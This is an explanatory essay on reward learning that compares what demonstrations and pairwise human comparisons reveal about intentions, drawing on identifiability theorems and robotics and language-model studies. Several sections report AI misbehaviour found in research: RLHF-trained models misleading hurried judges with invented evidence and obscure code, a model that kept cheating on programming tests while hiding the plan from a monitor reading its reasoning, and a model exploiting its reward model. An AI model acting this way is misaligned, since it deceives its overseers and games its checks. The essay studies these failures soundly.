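The quiet installation is best, but neither judge's comparisons will teach an assistant to do it. The trusting judge rewards an assistant that does nothing, and the suspicious judge rewards one that fills the log with messages the user doesn't want. No level of trust in between would help, because not trying always looks better than a quiet attempt. Not trying always produces the silent log, while a quiet attempt produces it only half the time and an error message the rest.

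Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, where the system looks better to the judge partly by making the judge overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, where the system accepts a worse result so that the judge underestimates it less. They prove that if the same events always produce the same record, and training favours a behaviour that isn't truly the best over one that is, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of these faults.

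A learner that knows what the judge believes can sometimes correct the resulting error. In the NumPy example, the learner can tell from other logs that not trying is worth 0. If it also knows that the trusting judge is 90 percent confident, it can work out from the 4.5 points that a quiet success is worth 5. When Lang and colleagues simulated this, the learner found the quiet installation with both kinds of judge.

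Sometimes even this isn't enough. In another of their examples, the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without the command, so the judge's answers depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. The learner can raise the score for succeeding with the command, lower the score for succeeding without it, and still fit every answer the judge could give, as long as the average stays the same. If it settles on the wrong pair of scores, it will teach the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity "genuine missing information about the intentions of the human", and no number of comparisons of the same logs will provide that information.

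More demonstrations wouldn't show how a result was reached if the learner had only the logs, because an expert who installs software quietly leaves the same log as one who does nothing. A recording of the expert's screen would show the command, whether the learner saw it as a demonstration or compared it with another recording.

### Approval without accuracy

Judges can also miss things because they don't have time to look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this during training. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but few people could read it all in that time. In the other task, ten students had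 ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

Wen and colleagues took models that had learned to imitate example answers and trained them further against automatic stand-ins for human judgement. One version of the story task used a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. Another used a model trained on people's verdicts on answers about stories. For programming, the stand-in was whether the code passed the two easiest tests.

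Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in the two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. People also became worse at spotting errors. In the Chatbot Arena version, they accepted 46.7 percent of wrong answers before the models' extra training and 70.2 percent after it. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write code that was harder to read.

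A model that had only imitated examples was about as accurate and less misleading, which looks like strong evidence against comparisons. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged this evidence in 2026, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found from the code that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model writing the answers received only the first part of each story, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't include enough to answer the question.

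Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full story for both models, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the other changes but cut off the stories again, the model learned to do little better than guess. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two versions, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of the problems.

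Wen and colleagues reply, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they left the story out on purpose to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts. Their setup is reasonable to study, but it makes the original result much narrower, since it shows only what can happen when a judge can't check the answer. Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that a reward model of the same general kind can teach accuracy when it has the text to check against.

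### Marking steps and marking answers

Mathematics makes it easier to measure what a judge gains by seeing the process, because people can mark each line of a written solution separately. Suppose a problem asks how many apples are in two bags that hold two apples each. A solution that adds the number of bags to the number of apples in each bag gets the correct answer, four. A judge who sees only the answer will approve it, and a model that learns this method will get five apples for three bags of two, instead of six.

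Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. On school problems, models that learned from final answers got about as many answers right as models that learned from the steps, and needed less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 percent in the best earlier work to 3.4 percent. The researchers counted imitating worked solutions as learning from the process, so demonstrations that included their steps were one way to provide the information about reasoning that final answers lacked.

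The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on these marks. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, that reward model picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained on final answers.

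In both studies, people marked steps as right or wrong one at a time instead of comparing pairs, and the gains came from examining the steps. A comparison between two possible next lines could draw on the same information. The person making it would need some idea of where each line was leading, because a valid line can still be no help. Judging a clip by its regret requires the same kind of foresight.

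*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length, largely by automatically checking its final answers to mathematics and programming problems. This was an important success for judging final answers, at a time when many expected judging individual steps to become standard. DeepSeek had also tried a reward model for individual steps but gave up on it because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

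Checking answers is much less useful for proofs, where people want the reasoning itself. Later that year DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeekMath-V2, to grade whole proofs for rigour, and used the grades to improve the proofs it wrote. Other developers have models write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so they get complete feedback on whether a proof is valid without anyone reading it. A valid proof can still be needlessly long or hard to follow.

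Grading a model's reasoning can also make the reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), researchers at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tests. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but no longer wrote about it. A judge who read the reasoning would then have learned no more about how the model arrived at its program than a judge who read only the program.

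### What comparing itself loses

Much of what comparisons leave out would also be missing from a demonstration that showed equally little. If an answer is given without working, the reasoning is missing whether a person wrote the answer or only judged it. Including more of the working would help in both cases.

Hidden information affects demonstrations and comparisons differently, though. An expert installing NumPy can check whether it worked, so they will choose the quiet installation even if its log is uninformative. The suspicious judge can't check, and prefers the verbose log. The learner therefore gets an incomplete record of a good decision from the demonstration, but a mistaken judgment from the comparison. This supports the modest claim in settings where people who do a task know more about it than people who judge it, which probably includes a lot of work that AI systems now do out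 of sight.

The other losses come from giving one mark to a whole pair. A film of the coffee trip shows what the person did at every moment for eight seconds. If the person instead chooses between two films of the trip, one mark covers all eight seconds, and the learner has to work out which differences mattered. People can recover much of the lost information by comparing shorter or more varied clips, though this takes more comparisons. Somebody still has to think of including the right option, as with the toy dumbbell.

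## What unlimited demonstrations or comparisons would determine

Suppose one learner gets as many demonstrations of a task as it needs, and another gets people's comparisons of every possible pair of clips. If the strong claim is right, the first learner can find out something about people's intentions that the second never can. Researchers use the word identifiability for how far unlimited data of one kind would narrow down the reward function. Their theorems are the best case against the strong claim, because in several of them comparisons narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations do.

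### A choice from a longer menu

Jeon and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback as a choice that roughly maximises reward. For each kind, they specify the options the person chose from and a grounding function, which translates each option into behaviour that a reward function can score. For example, someone who switches off a robot chose between pressing the button and leaving it alone. The grounding function translates pressing it into the robot's movements so far, followed by standing still, and leaving it alone into whatever the robot was about to do. The learner can then treat the button press as a pairwise comparison. An untrodden carpet next to a paved path is also evidence, since people must have chosen not to walk on it.

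When people compare films of trips, the options are already pieces of behaviour, so they don't need to be translated into behaviour. Such a comparison differs from a demonstration only in the set of options, which contains two trips instead of every possible trip.

A single demonstration is more informative than a single comparison because it is a choice among more options, but this advantage disappears when data are unlimited. Suppose the coffee trip has a third route, which avoids the laptop but takes twelve seconds and so scores 4, while the long way still scores 6 and the short way 5. With the rationality parameter at 1, people will take the long way on 67 percent of trips, the short way on 24 percent and the third route on 9 percent. Among trips that don't use the third route, they take the long way 73 percent of the time, exactly as often as they would pick it in a comparison with the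 short way. The learner can therefore infer the same score differences from either kind of data.

This relies on people choosing between two routes in the same proportions regardless of what else is available. Sen's guest, who takes a mango from a full bowl but not the last one, does not choose this way. The learner also has to know every option the demonstrator had. Zeng and colleagues call this requirement a limitation of the standard model for demonstrations. It matters particularly for language models, because nobody can list every answer an expert might have written.

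### What "determine" means

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a person's reward function. They treat a source of data as a function that maps a person's reward function to all the data that person would ever produce. If two reward functions map to the same data, no learner can use that source to tell them apart.

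Data determine a reward function "up to" a set of changes if those are the only changes that would leave the data the same. A hiker who measures only the climb from each mountain hut to the next knows the huts' altitudes up to a constant, because raising every hut by 100 metres would change none of the measurements.

When several reward functions fit the same data, Skalse and colleagues judge whether the ambiguity matters by what the reward function will be used for. If all of them make the same behaviour optimal, a robot that only has to behave well can use any of them.

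### The door on the way to the desk

One change that often makes no difference to behaviour is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives each situation a number, called its potential, and changes the reward for every step by this rule:

new reward = old reward + discount × potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that comes one step later is worth 0.9 times as much.

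Suppose the person with the coffee has to go from the start to a door and then to the desk. They get 10 points for reaching the desk and nothing for any other step. Suppose also that the door has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of zero.

| Step | Only the desk counts | With a potential of 5 at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to door | 0 | 4.5 |
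| Waiting at the door | 0 | −0.5 |
| Door back to start | 0 | −5 |
| Door to desk | 10 | 5 |

Under the original function, the direct trip scores 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and under the new one it scores 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. A trip with one pause at the door scores 8.1 under both. Someone who walks to the door and stays there forever gains 4.5 points and then slowly loses them all, so that trip scores zero under both. Comparisons of whole trips therefore can't distinguish the two functions.

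Demonstrations can't distinguish the two functions either. The new function lowers the total of immediate and later rewards by 5 points for every option at the door, so the differences between the options stay the same. With the rationality parameter at 1, a person at the door goes on to the desk 66 percent of the time, waits 24 percent and turns back 10 percent under either function.

Yet the functions disagree about something that looks like part of an intention. Under the original, the door matters only as a step towards the desk. Under the other, reaching the door is worth something in itself, and the desk is worth less. Demonstrations do rule out a simple liking for the door. If the person got 4.5 points for each arrival there and lost nothing afterwards, walking in and out for ever would score about 23.7 and delivering the coffee only 13.5, so they would never reach the desk. But demonstrations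 can't rule out a liking for the door that later steps exactly cancel out.

A comparison of two short clips can show whether reaching the door is an end in itself or only a means of reaching the desk, which no number of demonstrations of this task would show. In one clip the person reaches the door, and in the other they stand still at the start. If only the desk counts, both clips score zero and people should choose each half the time. With the potential at the door, the clips score 4.5 and zero, and people should choose the first 99 percent of the time.

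The result depends on people judging clips by total reward. If they judge by regret, as the van-driving experiment suggests they often do, they will choose the first clip 71 percent of the time under either function. A learner that wrongly assumed they judge by total reward would then assign 0.9 points to reaching the door itself.

Demonstrations could also distinguish the functions if the task ended at the door, because no later steps would cancel the 4.5 points. Someone with the new function would walk there, while someone who cared only about the desk would have no reason to.

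### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved general versions of these results, assuming that the learner knows how people choose and that any noisy choices follow a rule like Bradley-Terry.

| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people who choose noisily | Potential shaping, redistribution between chance outcomes, and steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and steps nobody can reach |
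| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the overall scale of the rewards, and in some settings much more |

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a version of the limit on demonstrations to a 2002 paper by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and stresses that richer data don't remove it. The same limit appears in robotics, where the method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) learns which action an expert prefers in each situation, but not how good one situation is compared with another.

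The other gap in demonstrations, redistribution, arises when an action has random outcomes. Suppose pressing a button on a machine produces espresso half the time and filter coffee the other half, and the person drinks whatever comes out. One reward function gives 6 points for espresso and 2 for filter coffee, and another gives 4 for either. Pressing the button is worth 4 points on average under both, so no number of demonstrations would show whether the person prefers espresso. If they compared a clip of each drink, they would choose espresso 98 percent of the time under the first function and half the time under the second.

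Comparisons of fragments determine so much partly because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including an empty one that scores zero. Real experiments are usually more restrictive. If every clip lasts one second, adding a point to the reward for every second won't change anyone's answers, but it could make a robot stall instead of finishing its task. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly how limits on length would affect what comparisons can determine.

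For language models, the difference between the two kinds of data is smaller. Zeng and colleagues explain that comparisons don't normally determine a unique reward function, but they do once the learner knows the reward of one reference answer. Demonstrations have the same limitation if each answer counts as a single choice and people choose what to write by the same rule they use to compare answers. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a question then changes neither the comparisons nor the answer people would write.

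### Why mistakes help

A person who never makes a mistake can reveal less than one who does. If someone always chooses the better clip, the learner finds out the order of the clips but not how much better one is than another. People who sometimes choose the worse clip do so more often when the two are close in quality, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often they do. Similarly, a demonstrator who always takes the best route doesn't show how much worse the others are.

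How much better one outcome is than another matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a slow route always delivers lukewarm coffee, while a fast route delivers hot coffee 45 percent of the time and otherwise ends in a spill. If hot coffee scores 10 and a spill scores zero, the fast route is worth 4.5 on average. The person should therefore take the fast route if lukewarm coffee scores 4 and the slow route if it scores 6. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes give the same ranking in both cases, but a perfect demonstrator would show which route is better by taking it.

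This is an advantage for demonstrations, and a learner that only counts which route's clips win can do even worse. If lukewarm coffee scores 4 and a judge sees one clip from each route, the slow route wins 55 percent of the time even though the fast route is better. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes the general problem, in which a judge who always picks the higher-scoring clip can favour the worse way of behaving. Judging by regret should help because it doesn't reward luck, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that regret has better identifiability than total reward.

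People can also compare the gambles themselves, such as lukewarm coffee for certain against a 45 percent chance of hot coffee and a 55 percent chance of a spill. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough comparisons like this recover the relative sizes of the rewards, leaving open only their overall scale and the changes that noisy comparisons of whole trips also leave open. Once again, comparisons are no less informative than demonstrations when they offer the choice that the demonstrator faces.

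Noisy comparisons of outcomes could reveal the sizes too, but theorems about unlimited data don't show how many comparisons this would take. With the rationality parameter at 1, a person comparing lukewarm coffee with a spill makes a mistake about once in 56 comparisons if lukewarm coffee scores 4, and about once in 400 if it scores 6. A learner would need hundreds of answers to distinguish these scores. It would also need to assume the correct form of the noise, because a person who gets distracted at a fixed rate makes mistakes that show nothing about size.

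### Using the answer somewhere else

In a fixed environment, most of what the data leave undetermined about the reward function makes no difference to the best behaviour. A robot with either reward function for the door will take the coffee straight to the desk. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The study used those preferences to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, and didn't have to find the one true reward function to do so.

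Changing the environment is more dangerous. Suppose a new coffee machine pours espresso nine times out of ten, and the person could have tea instead, which is worth 5 points. With the old machine, both reward functions recommended tea. With the new one, pressing the button is worth 5.6 points under the function that gives espresso 6 and filter coffee 2, but still 4 under the function that gives both coffees 4. The first function now recommends pressing the button while the second still recommends tea, and nothing the person did with the old machine shows which is right.

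Skalse and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. If a source of data doesn't determine how reward is distributed among an action's possible results, the learned reward for that action can have any average value in a new environment where those results have different probabilities. The theorem requires rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, which is a realistic condition because people care about results.

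*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests that when several reward functions fit the data, one should choose the option with the smallest loss in the worst case. Most methods instead pick one of those functions and treat it as true. With the new coffee machine, pressing the button could leave the person 1 point worse off than the better choice would, while making tea could leave them at most 0.6 points worse off, so a robot using this method would make tea.

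Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. A study of car ownership there inferred people's preferences from what they did under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict what would happen under a lower one. Such predictions depend on both the data and assumptions about how people choose.

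### Five queries or unlimited queries

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of data against each other most directly. It models a reward function as a set of weights on features of the environment, such as the colour of a square on a grid. Each piece of feedback from an expert who never errs rules out some choices of weights. The fewer choices remain, the more precisely the feedback identifies what the expert wants.

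They prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible weights than unlimited demonstrations. A perfect demonstration shows that one trip is at least as good as every other trip from the same start, and comparisons could establish each of those facts separately. Comparisons can also rank the trips the demonstrator didn't choose. An expert who always takes the long way with the coffee never shows whether the short way over the laptop is better than the twelve-second route, which a robot would need to know if someone blocked the long way.

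This advantage comes partly from assuming that demonstrators are perfect. In the earlier example with noisy demonstrators, people took the short way on 24 percent of trips and the twelve-second route on 9 percent, so their demonstrations showed how the two ranked. The theorem also assumes that at least one ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, which might not be true in a very simple environment.

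With little data, the result reverses. Larian and colleagues simulated feedback on a small grid with two features. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest possible weights, because each one contrasts the best action with the alternatives at every square along the way, while a comparison gives only one constraint. They then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, averaging over 100 random samples for each number. Comparisons did almost as well as demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries but never did better.

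So the same study undermines the strong claim and supports the modest one, at least per query.

Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can leave preferences undetermined that feedback in another environment would reveal. Suppose every route through a house passes the same window exactly once. The view adds the same amount to every trip, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons of those trips can show how much people value it. Either could show this in a house where people can avoid the window. When the researchers sampled 200 small layouts, some narrowed the weights to a small range and others left a wide one.

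They then tested a method that first picks informative layouts and then picks informative queries within them. One test used 50 grid layouts, with a fifth held back to test the learned rewards. Robots taught this way performed perfectly on the held-back layouts, whether they learned from demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations needed an average of 4.3 layouts and comparisons 6.3. When queries were spread at random over the layouts, both kinds of feedback left substantial errors. Choosing the right layouts therefore mattered more in this test than choosing between demonstrations and comparisons. However, the simulated teacher knew the true reward function, which real teachers can't write down, so these results are closer to a best case than to what we should expect in practice.

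### Values and mistakes

All of these results assume that the learner knows how people turn what they want into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations. The learner has to infer both from behaviour alone.

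Even unlimited demonstrations can't determine what a person wants, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A person who carries coffee the long way round a laptop may want to keep the laptop dry and be good at planning. Or they may want to soak the laptop but plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would help. Or they may want nothing and take the long way automatically.

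More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner can already predict everything the person will do in every situation. Moving the laptop, for example, would only show the perverse person failing to soak it in a new place. The consequences could be serious, because whatever the robot does, its shortfall will be at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence.

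Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual way of choosing among explanations, preferring the simplest, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Putting a minus sign on each turns a sensible pair into its perverse opposite and barely lengthens the program, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The pair in which the person wants nothing is simpler still, because describing it requires only the behaviour itself.

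The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include people's actual biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete description of those people would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and it is less certain than the rest.

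People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. A learner needs some of these assumptions to infer what a person values, however much behaviour it observes.

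The argument applies equally to comparisons, because picking one of two films is also behaviour, and someone who wanted to soak the laptop could perversely pick the wrong film every time. But the two kinds of data can complement each other if the learner makes the plausible assumption that people judge finished results better than they plan for them. For example, if a beginner loses every game of chess, a learner that assumes good planning will treat thousands of games as evidence that the beginner wants to lose. A learner that assumes people are better at judging results needs only one comparison between winning and losing to correct that mistake.

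Small errors in the assumptions matter too. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every practical model of human choice is partly wrong. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, despite much evidence that they don't. Skalse and Abate also cite research showing that a wrong guess about which options a person had can be catastrophic. This danger arises mainly with demonstrations.

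### A reward function is not an intention

The main objection to using these theorems against the strong claim is that they are about reward functions, while an intention also includes a plan the person has settled on and often a reason. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction. If a robot only has to imitate someone, it doesn't matter whether the reward function it infers matches "the true intentions of the demonstrator", but it does matter if researchers want to understand the person. They add that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing, so some ambiguity is unavoidable.

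The objection is correct about the theorems, but it applies equally to inverse reinforcement learning, which also produces a reward function. A stronger reply is that a learner with unlimited comparisons of fragments can reproduce the demonstrations without having seen any, if people act and judge in the way Skalse and colleagues assume and the learner knows how noisy their actions and judgments are. It can work out the reward for every possible step from the comparisons, then use those rewards to calculate how often people would take each action in each situation. Whatever anyone could infer from the real demonstrations, about plans and reasons as well as rewards, they could also infer from the calculated ones.

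This reply doesn't cover the best remaining case for the strong claim, which is someone who always goes left around a table but thinks the right-hand route is just as good. A learner given this person's comparisons would predict that they go left half the time. Their demonstrations would show them going left every time, which is evidence of a settled plan, or at least a habit, that the comparisons don't contain.

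It isn't a very strong one, because comparisons don't have to be between films of the two routes. Just before the person sets off, someone could ask whether they would rather go left as planned or switch to the right. A person who has settled on the left will usually prefer to keep to it. If they don't mind switching, a robot that clears the right-hand path will do them no harm.

The same question works when much more is at stake. Suppose someone can't rank staying in a poor democracy against moving to a richer country without political freedom. Until they decide, they have no intention for demonstrations or comparisons to capture. Once they have decided to leave, they can say they would rather keep packing than unpack.

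## What a few demonstrations or comparisons teach robots and game-playing agents

Theorems about unlimited data don't settle the modest claim, because data is always limited in practice. Someone teaching a robot arm might guide it five times or answer 15 comparison questions. To judge which is the better use of the teacher's time, researchers need a common unit for how much the robot learns from each.

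### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in a learner's uncertainty from a piece of data, measured in bits. A learner that assigns equal probability to two reward functions has one bit of uncertainty, which falls to zero once data identifies the right one.

In the coffee trip example, the odds that the laptop matters start out even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A program asks the person to choose between films of the long way and the short way. If they choose the long way, the odds that the laptop matters rise to 80 percent, which leaves 0.72 bits. If they choose the short way, the odds fall to 25 percent, which leaves 0.81 bits. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.77 bits, so the question has an information gain of 0.23 bits. Asking about the two photographs of the cup on the desk has a gain of zero.

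Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the same quantity in another way:

information gain = learner's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

For the two films this is 0.99 − 0.76, or 0.23 again. The second term matters because a question can be useless even when its answer is hard to predict. An earlier method selected questions only by how hard their answers were for the robot to predict, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing two identical films is a perfect question by that standard. A less extreme example is asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. When people answered questions from each method, they found the ones chosen for information gain easier.

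A comparison with two possible answers can provide at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can provide several because it is a choice among many more options. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a person answering comparisons provides only a few hundred bits an hour. The contractors in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* took three to five seconds per answer, which is about 700 to 1,200 answers an hour. At that rate, an average answer would provide well under one bit.

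Bits are an imperfect measure of what a learner knows about someone's intentions, because a bit of information about whether the laptop matters counts the same as a bit about how fast the person likes to walk.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons on eight grids, each with 25 by 25 coloured squares. The reward function had three weights, for the amounts of red, green and blue in a square. A simulated person who never made mistakes answered ten queries, and the program picked each query to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it could. The researchers repeated this with 50 different reward functions and tested the results on four grids that the program hadn't learned from.

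The first few demonstrations ruled out many possibilities, but later ones added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the possibilities further. A program that could ask for either did better than one limited to demonstrations and needed fewer queries than one limited to comparisons.

Demonstrations probably level off because even perfect ones never show how the person ranks the routes they wouldn't take, which is also the reason behind Larian and colleagues' theorem. In their own simulations, comparisons didn't overtake demonstrations within 20 queries, perhaps partly because the researchers sampled queries at random instead of choosing them carefully.

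These results support the modest claim for the first few queries, at least with a perfect demonstrator.

### Unreliable people

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people with different values of the rationality parameter. The most informative demonstration was more informative than the most informative comparison when the parameter was high, but less informative when it was low, even though the simulated person was equally reliable at both.

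They explain this with a small example in which the order flips when the parameter is near 1. In a version with simple numbers, a robot is learning how someone wants their coffee carried. The person cares about either speed or height, and wants either a lot of it or very little. These four possibilities are equally likely, which gives two bits of uncertainty.

The person can demonstrate any of 12 movements. Six vary the speed: one is very fast, one very slow, two slightly fast and two slightly slow. The other six vary the height in the same way. If the person wants speed, the very fast movement scores 2 points, the slightly fast ones 1 each, the slightly slow ones −1 each and the very slow one −2. The movements that vary the height each score 0.5. In the comparison, the robot shows the person the very fast and very slow movements.

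| Rationality parameter | Gain from one demonstration | Gain from one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 1 | 0.45 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 2 | 1.18 bits | 0.50 bits |

An unreliable person often demonstrates one of the slight movements, or one that varies the thing they don't care about, and the robot learns little from either. The comparison excludes those options. But there is an even chance that the person cares about height, in which case the comparison is useless, so on average it provides at most half a bit of information. A reliable person usually demonstrates the extreme movement they want, which shows both what they care about and which direction they prefer.

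People are seldom as reliable at giving demonstrations as at making comparisons, since driving a robot is harder than watching one. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people do both on a grid, with slippery controls that made demonstrating difficult. The participants' comparisons were nearly perfect. A program that estimated each person's reliability learned more from their demonstrations than one that set the reliability parameter to 1, and the benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of data to request.

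Overestimating someone's reliability does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner treats that person's mistakes as deliberate. In one test, the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a trip. A program that set the reliability parameter to 1 missed 37 percent of the possible improvement over random behaviour. Estimating the parameter reduced this to 11 percent, and a program that knew the exact biases missed 5 percent.

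To estimate the parameter, the researchers gave people a reward function and watched how well they followed it. This works in a laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the person's goal, but it is harder when the robot is still trying to learn what that goal is.

Ghosal and colleagues point out that a person's mistaken belief about where actions lead distorts their demonstration, because they have to plan with it, but needn't affect their comparison of two trips that have already taken place. A person who wrongly thinks a chair is blocking the long way will carry the coffee over the laptop, but can still pick the long way after watching videos of both trips.

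### One demonstration and fifteen questions

If demonstrations are good for a rough outline and comparisons for detail, it makes sense to use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called DemPref. The robot forms a rough estimate of the reward function from a person's demonstration of the task, then chooses comparisons for the person to make to refine the estimate. In one version, the person ranks two new movements alongside their own demonstration, so at least one of the options is reasonable.

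Bıyık and colleagues used simulated people to measure how much a demonstration contributed. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the program matched the accuracy that comparisons alone reached after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 with a robot arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. If a comparison takes five seconds, 25 of them take about two minutes, so a demonstration saves a person time only if it takes less than that to give.

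More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft, but for the robot arm, three slowed learning compared with one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the slowdown to poor demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce on the arm and several poor ones lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong estimate.

They also prove that asking for demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can't control what a demonstration shows, but it can choose questions about whatever the demonstration left unclear. Ghosal and colleagues' result is compatible with this because it concerns whether to ask for a demonstration at all.

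Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to move its hand to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. They steered the arm with a keyboard. Each person trained the robot once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants then watched tests of the learned reward functions in altered settings. They thought the robot did the task better when trained with both kinds of data, and they preferred that system for future use. They didn't find it significantly easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

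The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the test settings.

Suppose reaching the goal is worth 10 points, and the person's demonstrations keep well clear of the block. The demonstrations fit a penalty of 2 points for going near the block as well as they fit a penalty of 20. If every route in the new setting passes near the block, a robot with the smaller penalty would net 8 points by reaching the goal, so it goes ahead, while a robot with the larger penalty would net −10, so it stays where it is.

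Anyone watching the five demonstrations would have known what the person was trying to reach, yet the robot learned a reward function under which the goal wasn't worth pursuing. The failure was therefore more in the learning method than in the data. Bıyık and colleagues expect that more varied training settings and a better description of the task would fix it.

In the study, a few comparisons helped more than four extra demonstrations. The study doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons, because no group trained the robot with comparisons alone. The awkward keyboard, which several participants complained about, also put demonstrations at a disadvantage. But awkward controls are common in robotics, so the result is still a fair test of the modest claim for many real robots.

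Robotics researchers were still working on the same weakness in 2026. A handful of similar demonstrations lacks contrast, so Amin and colleagues added trajectories the person didn't prefer, and Ngui and colleagues moved the laptop.

### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari video games without showing them the score. Each agent first learned to imitate demonstrations by an expert game tester, then improved using a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program with access to the score made the comparisons instead of a person, which allowed many more experiments.

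About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combined method to beat imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress.

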